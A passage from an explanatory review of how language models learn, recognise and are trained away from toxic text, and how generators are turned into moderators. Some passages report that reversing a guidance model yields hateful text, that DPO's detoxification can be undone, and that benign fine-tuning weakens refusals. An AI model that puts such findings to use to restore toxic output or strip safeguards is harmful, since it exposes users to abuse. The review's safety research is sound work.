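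This two-model method resembles the Gopher team's proposal to make separate copies of a model for the two jobs, except that both models work on the same reply. Self-debiasing instead uses a single model and relies on that model's knowledge of toxic text, so filtering such text out of the pretraining data might make the method less effective.

Training a separate helper model on toxic text keeps that additional toxic knowledge out of the generator, but GPT-2 had already learned to write abuse in pretraining. Anyone who runs it without the helper gets the original behaviour. Pairing an anti-expert with a generator trained on filtered text would keep toxic knowledge more separate from the generator, but none of the three studies tried this.

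The anti-expert can also be misused, because reversing the sign of α would favour the words it prefers. Liu and colleagues showed that this kind of reversal works, using models of positive and negative film reviews. GPT-2 alone continued neutral prompts positively 50% of the time. The same pair of models raised this to 94% when steering towards positive text and cut it to 4% when steering towards negative text. The researchers acknowledge that people could use such a method to produce hateful text.

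### Can a model write what it doesn't understand?

The argument from Bayes' rule suggests that a good enough generator can also recognise what it generates. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) presents evidence that today's models often can't. It hypothesises that when a model and a person are equally good at producing something, the person will understand it considerably better.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue and summarising. They compared how well each model produced an answer with how well it picked the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at producing answers but did worse than them at choosing. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The models also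 often made mistakes when answering questions about text they had just written.

One explanation the researchers offer is that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. This is compatible with Bayes' rule, which requires accurate probabilities for every text the classifier might see. A model can write well by keeping to sentences it handles reliably, but a moderator has to judge comments the model would never write. The researchers' tests also asked the models for an answer instead of comparing probabilities, so the tests may have missed some of what the models had learned.

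Later studies found similar gaps. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes cases in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had models choose the best of several answers they had written, and found that they weren't reliably better at this than at producing a good answer. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models contain conflicting representations of the same concept.

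There is also evidence that recognition can improve faster than generation. *UQ* (2025), a study of very hard questions, found that models' ability to check answers grew faster than their ability to produce them, though the trend became noisier when the researchers added more models. OpenAI's o3 was better at checking answers than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at producing them.

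None of these studies measured toxicity, where the gap can be reversed and a model can recognise toxic text almost perfectly but still write it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, separated toxic from harmless ToxiGen sentences with an AUC of 0.995. Yet when the researchers used ToxiGen sentences as prompts, 39.5% of the model's continuations were toxic.

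One remedy is to train a model so that its writing agrees better with its judgements. *RankAlign* (2025) measures the correlation between how likely a model is to write each possible answer and how strongly it endorses that answer when asked. Training on this measure reduced the gap between writing and judgement by an average of 31.8%. The same goal would suit a chatbot, which shouldn't write text it would classify as abusive, though the study wasn't about toxicity.

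*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* takes a similar approach to toxic text. Each model listed words that often appeared in its own toxic output, checked sentences containing any of them, and rewrote those it classified as toxic. After DPO training on the pairs of original and rewritten sentences, the toxic share of output fell from 39.5% to 20.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 33.7% to 8.0% in a smaller Llama model.

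### Newer uses of toxic models

DExperts has to run its extra models for every word, and they must share the main model's vocabulary. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, used a toxic model to write training data instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech, then generated text that the original model found much more probable than the toxic one did. The score for a text x is:

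s(x) = log P_base(x) − log P_toxic(x)

Fine-tuning on high-scoring text moves a model's weights roughly in the opposite direction from training on hate speech. Fine-tuning on such text from GPT-2 XL reduced toxicity in OPT, Falcon and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters, with the same settings for each. Developers don't need the toxic model after fine-tuning, so they never have to release it or run it alongside the generator.

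*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) applies the idea to existing training data. A language model rewrites toxic documents while a small toxic model identifies the words to suppress. The program produces several versions and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original. This might preserve more useful text than filtering, though a model trained on the rewritten documents would presumably learn less about recognising abuse.

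The method that *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes estimates how a text is likely to continue before choosing the next word, which addresses the short-sightedness of self-debiasing. It lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8. The paper lists GeDi at 0.217 and DExperts at 0.128, but those figures come from the 2021 tests, in which unguided GPT-2 Large scored 0.520. The two baselines probably differ because Perspective API changed between the tests. The new method may well be better, but these figures can't show by how much.

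Some newer methods need no separate toxic model. *DSCD* (2025) steers a model away from its layers most associated with toxic output, and reports an average safety improvement of nearly 12% over earlier methods. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the numerical form of the prompt rather than the choice of words, so it doesn't need the token probabilities that GeDi, DExperts and self-debiasing depend on.

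## Where toxicity is represented inside a model, before and after safety training

The generators that GeDi and DExperts guide had already learned about toxic text in pretraining. Researchers can look inside such a generator to test whether it uses the same internal parts to recognise and write toxic text, and whether safety training removes those parts. If the parts remain, a chatbot trained to be polite may still have most of what it needs to moderate toxic text.

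An early study, *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021), suggested that information about toxicity might be easy to isolate. The researchers hid the offensive words in toxic sentences and compared the activity of models such as BERT before and after. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, and once they removed those directions, almost none of the sentences still registered as toxic. The study deliberately tested only recognition, not text generation.

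### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, linked the two abilities in GPT-2 Medium. This model has 24 layers and represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, which every layer updates. Part of each layer consists of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two sets of weights. Its key vector k determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current activity x, and its value vector v is what the neuron then adds to that activity. Together, a layer's neurons add:

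Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The function σ keeps a neuron's response m close to zero unless x and k point in roughly the same direction.

Each value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. If a neuron has value vector v and response m, it multiplies the probability of a word with vector e by about exp(m × v · e), before rescaling. Suppose v · e is 2 for "turnip", which again stands in for an insult. A response of 1 makes "turnip" about 7.4 times as likely, while a response of 0.1 with the same value vector makes it only about 1.2 times as likely.

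The researchers first trained a probe on 561,808 labelled comments from Jigsaw, using the activity in GPT-2's last layer. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The trained probe is a direction in the model's activity, so they could search for neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way, and they selected the 128 closest. Many of these neurons made insults or obscenities more likely, so a probe trained only to recognise toxic comments had led the researchers to weights that help GPT-2 write them. The neurons specialised to some extent. One made swear words more likely, and another did the same for words about arrogance and hypocrisy.

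To check that these directions affect what the model writes, they subtracted them from the last layer while GPT-2 continued 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6.

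Some of this overlap may come from the choice of layer. The last layer feeds directly into next-word prediction, so a direction found there probably reflects toxic vocabulary. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses the same parts to recognise and write politely worded threats.

### What preference training changes

Lee and colleagues then made GPT-2 less toxic with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The 4chan researchers also used this method. DPO compares the model's new probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original, which discourages unnecessarily large changes.

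The researchers made 24,576 pairs by having GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia. For the toxic half, they used the probe to push GPT-2's activity towards toxic text, so here too a tool built to recognise toxicity was used to generate it. After DPO, average toxicity on the provocative prompts was 0.208, less than half its original level.

The toxic neurons were still there after safety training. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the original, and the toxic value vectors had hardly changed. But small changes in earlier layers shifted the activity away from the directions that trigger the toxic neurons, so they responded less strongly and added less to the output.

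The shift came from many neurons that were nearly inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron's response is slightly negative rather than zero. DPO moved these neurons' value vectors a little in one direction, and the negative responses turned that into a push in the opposite direction. Each push was tiny, but together they were enough to bypass the toxic neurons.

Fine-tuning often leaves weights close to their starting values, so the high similarity alone doesn't prove that the ability survived. Lee and colleagues had better evidence, because they could undo the change and bring toxicity back to its original level.

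*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-authored, found this explanation incomplete. To measure how much of DPO's effect selected neurons account for, the researchers took four original models and set only those neurons' responses to their average levels after DPO. The table gives toxicity scores from the classifier Detoxify on the same provocative prompts.

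| Model | Original | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | Four large groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activity away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues changed all the neurons that reduced toxicity, they came close to DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models.

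The evidence for a toxicity direction is stronger than the evidence for a few toxic neurons. In all four models, a probe trained on Jigsaw comments was more than 91% accurate, and subtracting the probe's direction made the output less toxic. Recognition and generation therefore seem to share a direction that many neurons contribute to. Deleting a few hundred neurons would not be enough to stop these models from producing toxic text.

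Some researchers want to erase the information a model uses to distinguish toxic text from harmless text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's last layer to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones, token by token. At the same time, they trained the language model to make the classifier fail while keeping the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. This reduced GPT-2 Small's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.512 to 0.191 and barely changed its perplexity.

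If this method fully succeeded, the generator would be a poor basis for a moderator, but the researchers didn't test how well the models recognised toxic comments. They measured what the models wrote, their fluency and their general knowledge. A new probe, perhaps in an earlier layer, might also still detect toxicity, because the models were trained against only one small classifier in one layer.

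### Less toxic models encode more about their input

Lee and colleagues studied one small model in detail. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 models from families such as OLMo, Llama and Mistral, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled 25 continuations per prompt, and scored the prompts and continuations with Perspective API.

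They also recorded each layer's activity, averaged over the tokens of either the prompt or the continuation, and trained linear probes to predict the toxicity scores from it. They measured how strongly a model encodes toxicity by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. The table shows the highest correlation in any layer, averaged over six base models.

| Activity taken from | Toxicity predicted | Correlation |
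|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Prompt | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

While writing a continuation, the models encoded about as much information about the toxicity of the prompt as about the toxicity of their own text. This information was strongest in the first third of the layers and then declined, whereas Lee and colleagues found the most toxic neurons in the middle and upper layers. Waldis and colleagues suggest that lower layers build a detailed representation of the text and upper layers turn it into words. The best layers for a probe that recognises toxicity may therefore differ from the best layers for intervening on what the model writes.

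In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, less toxic models encoded more about the toxicity of their input. On toxic prompts, the toxicity of a model's output had a correlation of −0.89 with how well a probe could recover the prompt's toxicity from the model's activity during the continuation. But less toxic models encoded less about how toxic their own continuations would be, with a correlation of 0.71.

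This is the opposite of the pattern across the Gopher models, where more toxic generation went with better recognition, probably because half of these models had been instruction-tuned. On toxic prompts, the six base models had an expected maximum toxicity between 0.58 and 0.63, while the instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. A correlation across all the models therefore mostly measures the difference between the two groups, and is little help in explaining why one base model is more toxic than another. Instruction tuning made the models less toxic and also increased the amount of information about the prompt's toxicity, particularly in the upper layers.

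Part of the pattern may have less interesting explanations. An instruction-tuned model may answer a toxic prompt with a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant, and a probe could then detect the prompt's toxicity from that reply. When the researchers left out continuations with such phrases, the tuned models' toxicity scores rose slightly but stayed below those of the base models. They left them out only when computing toxicity scores, so the phrases could still have helped the probes. If a model rarely writes anything toxic, the toxicity of its output also varies little, which would lower the probe's correlation with it even if the model encoded its output just as well.

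### Obscenities, insults and threats

Perspective API also scores particular kinds of toxicity. Waldis and colleagues measured how much each kind depends on single words by taking the score of the most toxic word in a prompt and subtracting the score of the whole prompt. The average difference was positive for profanity and sexually explicit text, where one word is often enough. It was around zero or below for insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity, which depend more on context. For example, "See you tomorrow" can be a threat even though none of its words is threatening.

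Base models encoded threats less strongly than profanity and also copied them less. After toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity was 0.63 for profanity, 0.57 for insults and 0.54 for threats. These scores were higher than those of the original human continuations by 0.36, 0.29 and 0.13. Across six kinds of toxicity, the models wrote more of the kinds they encoded more strongly, with a correlation of up to 0.81.

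Models that encode more about their input are less toxic than other models, but the kinds of toxicity that models encode best are also the kinds they write most. This is probably because an obscene word is easy both to detect and to repeat. For moderation, this means that a probe that works well on profanity may work much less well on threats, which can matter more to the person who receives them.

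### Changes during detoxification and pretraining

Waldis and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya 23 that other researchers had detoxified with DPO. As expected, these models wrote less toxic text, but probes recovered much less information about toxicity from them, especially in the upper layers. Probes also became worse at recovering the number of words in the prompt, so DPO had evidently disturbed information unrelated to toxicity too.

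Detoxification with DPO reduced the information about toxicity that linear probes could find, which fits poorly with the idea that DPO leaves everything in place and only bypasses it. Both findings can be true, because the weights of the toxic neurons could remain intact while the activity they produce changes enough to make toxicity harder for a linear probe to read. Instruction tuning, by contrast, increased the information that probes could find, so lower toxicity doesn't always come with better encoding of the input.

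Another case study followed OLMo through pretraining. By 100,000 steps, fairly early in pretraining, both the model's toxicity and how strongly it encoded toxicity were close to their final values. After that, the main change was more consistent results across probes. Removing toxic text only from the later part of pretraining might therefore have little effect on either, though the researchers didn't vary the data to test this.

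### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

Safety training usually aims to produce refusals as well as polite language. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that refuses a request also represents it as harmful. Harmful requests differ from toxic text, but the question is similar because it separates recognising something bad from deciding how to respond.

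The researchers looked at a model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that tell the model to begin its answer. They focused on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the activity for accepted harmful requests resembled the activity for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, it resembled the activity for harmless requests that the model had accepted. The activity therefore reflected whether the request was harmful at the first point, and whether the model would accept it at the second.

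*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies two directions inside a model, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Steering along either could make the model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions had different meanings. A further test asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when steering along the refusal direction, which suggests that a model can be made to refuse a request it still judges harmless.

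Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary situation on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight safety-trained chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions, code and mathematics problems, to make 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One model complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

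The researchers applied probes trained on the original models to the new versions without changing the probes. At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.9987 in every version. The new versions were less likely to refuse, but they still represented the difference. The scores were this high partly because the test compared requests written for safety benchmarks with everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart. The probes were less accurate on requests from new sources.

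At the end of the prompt, however, the gap between harmful and harmless requests narrowed, typically to 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals and 87% in the others. With its original threshold, a probe there missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened versions, while a probe at the end of the request missed at most 3%. Someone who looked only at the end of the prompt might have concluded that fine-tuning was erasing the model's knowledge of harm.

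Traces of harmful training can also survive safety training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took Qwen1.5 models of three sizes and gave one copy of each safety training alone. They trained another copy on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. Both copies then complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers translated the model's internal activity during each refusal into its 20 highest-ranked words and counted those that named a harmful goal or method. At every size, the copy with earlier harmful training had more of these words on average. The largest average difference was only about 0.1 words per list, so the trace is faint.

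*HARC* (2026) also found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal. It introduced a fine-tuning method that couples them, so that a model that represents a request as harmful is more likely to refuse it.

### Information that a model carries but may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activity, but not that the model uses it. For example, Cao and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a request was longer than average. At the end of the prompt, it reached an AUC of between 0.89 and 0.94, even though length is unlikely to be why a model refuses a request.

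A probe that is too flexible can also learn a pattern of its own. Waldis and colleagues therefore used linear probes and checked them with control tasks, where the labels are arbitrary and a probe that does well is relying on its own capacity to learn. But a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so the drops in probe performance after DPO don't prove that the information had gone.

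To find out whether a model uses information about toxicity, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and measure the effect on its output. Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did this in their steering experiments. Waldis and colleagues instead skipped one layer at a time in the OLMo base model, from layer 2 to layer 10, where toxicity is strongly encoded. Expected maximum toxicity rose by an average of 2.0 points on a 100-point scale, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. Profanity rose by as much as 16 points, but threats rose only slightly.

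The researchers conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity helps a model write less toxic text. This is consistent with the polite prompt working better on the 4chan model, whose probes were also slightly more accurate. But skipping a layer removes everything the layer does, not just its information about toxicity, so the experiment is suggestive at best. A fairer test would remove only the toxicity direction and compare the result with removing an unrelated direction of the same strength.

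### A probe as a cheap moderator

Moderation only requires that a probe can read the information about toxicity, whether or not the generator uses it. A developer can train a generator to be polite and still use its activations to classify what users write. This also avoids asking the model for a label, which safety-trained assistants sometimes refuse to give when the text is abusive.

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built such a system, called MLPM. They ran labelled prompts through a chat model, recorded the activity at the last token in each layer, and calculated the average for safe prompts and the average for harmful ones. MLPM classifies a new prompt according to which average it is closer to. If h is the new prompt's activity, μ is one of the averages and Σ describes how the activity varies, the distance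 is:

d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

This comparison gives less weight to differences in directions where prompts vary a lot. In one dimension, it is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so a difference of 2 counts as 0.5 if the standard deviation is 4, but a difference of 1 counts as 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5. MLPM makes this comparison in several layers and combines the results, giving more weight to the layers that were most informative in training.

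The researchers compared MLPM with guard models, which are separate language models fine-tuned for moderation. The table gives F1 averaged over eight collections of prompts and F1 on ToxicChat, a collection of messages sent to a chatbot and labelled for toxicity.

| System | Average F1 | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo 2 7B | 0.902 | 0.765 |
| MLPM on Llama 8B | 0.883 | 0.692 |
| MLPM on Mistral 7B | 0.876 | 0.663 |
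| MLPM on Qwen3 8B | 0.860 | 0.644 |
| WildGuard | 0.889 | 0.701 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.856 | 0.733 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.731 | 0.681 |

With OLMo 2, MLPM did better on average than any of the guard models. WildGuard is the fairest comparison because it comes from the same project as MLPM's training data, while the other guard models follow different definitions of harm. MLPM's advantage over WildGuard is small and disappears with the other three chat models. The ToxicChat scores are lower for every system and depend heavily on the chat model, so the high averages are a poor guide to how well MLPM would moderate ordinary abusive comments.

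MLPM's main advantage is that it adds less than 0.001% to the computing needed to process the prompt, which the chat model has to do anyway. About 1,000 labelled examples were enough for competitive results, and the system flagged only about 1% of harmless prompts. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.869 for a simpler, linear probe with 5,377 parameters, compared with 0.769 for Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion.

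Fine-tuning a generator seems to make it a better basis for this kind of moderator. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that MLPM worked adequately with base models on prompts like those it had been trained on, but was less reliable on other collections than with instruction-tuned models. They also followed OLMo 2 through training. F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.72 between 1 billion and 40 billion tokens, then by only about 0.06 over the rest of pretraining, which ran to 5 trillion. Supervised fine-tuning added about 0.10. The missing information that Waldis and colleagues found suggests that detoxification with DPO may have the opposite effect. A developer should therefore train and test the probe on the finished generator.

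The extra computation needed also depends on who is moderating. A company that runs a chatbot can check its users' messages with almost no extra computation, because the model already processes them. A newspaper would have to run a model with billions of parameters on every reader's comment just to obtain the model's internal activity, and if it only had access through an online interface, it usually couldn't see that activity at all.

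## Fine-tuning one base model into an assistant and a moderator

A newspaper that can't see a chatbot's internal activity can train its own moderator. The Gopher team proposed fine-tuning one copy of a base model into an assistant and another into a moderator. The team never tested this, but developers have since published several moderation models made roughly this way.

### Two copies, two kinds of training

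Suppose a developer has one base model and wants both an assistant and a moderator. The developer copies the weights, then trains the first copy on conversations with good replies and the second on texts with correct labels. Both copies still learn by predicting tokens, but different tokens count towards the loss:

A: L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Moderator: L = −log p(label | policy, text)

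Here x is the user's message, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of a good reply. The assistant learns to write the whole reply, and usually gets further training on preferences, for example with DPO. The moderator reads a policy and a comment but learns to write only the label. Abusive comments in its training data are context that it isn't trained to predict, like the masked tokens in SLUNG, so this training does not directly teach it to write abuse.

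Two full copies need twice the storage. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and two of them take up 28. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the base model and training a small addition for each job. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the version for a given job is:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A would contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The developer stores W once and switches between the additions. This saves memory but little computing. Each addition changes the model's internal activity, so the program has to process a message once as the assistant and again as the moderator.

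OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that reasoning about safety took up as much as 16% of all computing in some of the company's launches. To limit this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. It also sometimes runs the slower moderator in the background so that users don't have to wait.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's data

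Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) gives a reason for keeping toxic text that closely resembles the Gopher team's. Meta excluded websites known to contain a lot of personal information but did no further filtering, partly so that developers could use the models for tasks such as hate speech classification. It also filtered lightly to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, and because models trained on less heavily filtered data had needed fewer examples in safety training. That last finding fits the 4chan results, but Meta presents it as an observation, not a controlled experiment.

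Meta scored a tenth of the English data for toxicity with HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, and only about 0.2% of the documents scored 0.5 or more. Each document's score was the average over its lines, so a long page with one abusive comment could get a low score. The 0.2% figure therefore can't be compared with the 4.3% that Gehman and colleagues estimated for GPT-2's data using Perspective API.

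The Llama 2 base models produced about as much toxic text as similar models. On a test using ToxiGen prompts, 21.2% to 26.1% of their output was toxic, depending on model size, compared with 21.8% to 23.1% for the first Llama family. Meta speculated that its light filtering of the training data might explain why Llama 2 did no better than its competitors. Meta had no more heavily filtered version of Llama 2 to compare, so both the harm and the benefit of filtering lightly are uncertain.

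To make Llama 2-Chat, Meta first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of safe replies. Annotators then wrote provocative prompts and chose the safest of several replies to each. Meta used their choices to train a reward model, which scores how safe a reply is, and then trained the assistant to write replies that scored well. Making the assistant less toxic therefore already involved training a model to recognise toxicity, though this was a separate model that users never talked to.

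### Llama Guard

Five months later, Meta released Llama Guard, a moderator from the same family. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) made it from the smallest Llama 2 base model, which has 7 billion parameters. They took users' opening messages from conversations published by Anthropic and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's own experts in provoking bad behaviour then labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and replies. Violence and hate accounted for 1,750 of the messages and 1,909 of the replies.

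Each training example contains a list of rules, a conversation and an instruction to classify either the user's or the assistant's messages. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with the broken rule if there is one. The researchers wanted the model to follow whatever rules it was given, so in some examples they deleted the broken rule from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe".

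This training took very little compute. It used about three-quarters of the pairs, which would have come to fewer than 100 million tokens even if every example had been as long as the model allowed. Llama 2's pretraining used 2 trillion tokens, at least 20,000 times as many.

Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of unsafe examples.

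| Classifier | Llama Guard's own test messages | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

The first column favours Llama Guard, because the same experts labelled both the test and its training data, using the same rules. ToxicChat is a fairer test, since none of the three systems had trained on it, and Llama Guard's lead there is much smaller. Llama Guard's rules are easy to change, though. When the prompt included a description of OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each, its score on OpenAI's test rose to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's own service. A newspaper could revise its rules for comments in the same way, without retraining the model.

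The researchers also tested the original Llama 2 model on ToxicChat and gave it a score of zero because it never answered in the right format. For a fairer comparison, they fine-tuned both Llama 2 and Llama Guard on ToxicChat's training examples. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the examples to do about as well as Llama 2 did with all of them. Llama Guard's earlier training on labels made under one set of rules therefore helped it learn another set, but Llama 2 could also learn the task with enough examples.

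Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may write unethical or unsafe text if used as a chatbot, mainly because it wasn't safety-trained for chat. Outside testers found no risks beyond those of the base model. Meta therefore had a polite assistant and a capable moderator from one model family, and could train each for its job without restricting how it trained the other. This is good evidence that the Gopher team's proposal is practical. It doesn't show that toxic pretraining text was necessary, because Meta didn't build a second Llama Guard from a base model trained on filtered text for comparison.

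### Turning a finished assistant into a moderator

Some newer moderators start from a finished assistant instead of a base model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two such moderators with the assistants they came from, the open-weight gpt-oss models, which reason in writing before they answer. The moderators read a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and then label the text. OpenAI had developed this approach for an internal moderator, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts.

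The table shows how training as a moderator affected each model's performance as an assistant and as a moderator. The last three rows give the share of replies that were not unsafe when OpenAI tested the models as chatbots in difficult conversations.

| Test | Assistant, 120b | Moderator, 120b | Assistant, 20b | Moderator, 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on several policies at once | 32.5% | 46.3% | 32.1% | 43.6% |
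| F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | 0.804 | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.829 |
| F1 on ToxicChat | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.799 |
| Safe replies, non-violent hate | 89.5% | 87.2% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| Safe replies, threatening harassment | 83.2% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| Safe replies, threatening hate | 89.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 79.7% |

The accuracy figures are low because a text counted as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. A model that was right 85% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 44% of the time.

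Fine-tuning the models as moderators helped them most with applying several policies at once. ToxicChat scores rose by much less, presumably because the assistants were already fairly good at recognising toxicity. GPT-5-thinking, a general assistant, scored 0.810 on ToxicChat, slightly higher than either moderator. A separate moderator may therefore be more useful for enforcing detailed rules than for spotting ordinary abuse.

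The moderators were also less safe as chatbots in all three hate and harassment categories. For the larger model, the share of unsafe replies to threatening harassment rose from 16.8% to 23.3%. The moderators did better than the assistants in some categories of sexual content. OpenAI describes such declines in safety as minor, but recommends against using the moderators as chatbots at all. If the assistant and the moderator are separate copies of the model, the losses don't matter much, because the assistant keeps its original weights.

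OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model reasoning directly from a policy. A newspaper with years of moderated comments may therefore get better results by training a classifier on them than by using a larger model.

### Qwen3Guard and the problem of choosing a threshold

Qwen (2025), the team behind Alibaba's language models, made the Qwen3Guard moderators from its Qwen3 assistants, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The 1.19 million training examples included human-labelled and machine-written text. Safety-trained assistants rarely wrote unsafe replies, so the team used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base to write them. Large Qwen assistants then voted on labels for the examples that had none, and their safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

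Base models, assistants and moderators from the same family thus had different roles. The Gopher team had imagined two copies of a model, but a third copy without safety training is useful for writing examples of what the moderator should catch.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. To find such text, the team trained one model on data with extra safe examples and another on data with extra unsafe ones, and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. Users can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose one, which treats it as safe.

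The table gives F1 scores from the team's own tests. RTP-LX is a multilingual dataset derived from RealToxicityPrompts. The last column averages seven other English tests of users' messages, including ToxicChat. The Qwen3Guard averages are calculated here from the scores for each mode.

| Moderator | ToxicChat | RTP-LX, English | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.794 |
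| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.513 | 0.376 | 0.759 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.729 | 0.761 | 0.700 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.708 | 0.939 | 0.858 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.756 | 0.954 | 0.829 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.715 | 0.912 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.689 | 0.921 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.828 | 0.748 | 0.863 |

Qwen reports an average of 0.900 for the 8-billion-parameter model, the highest of any moderator, but this average uses whichever mode did better on each test. Someone moderating real comments doesn't know in advance which mode will work better on the next one. In either mode alone, the average is about 0.86, slightly below PolyGuard's.

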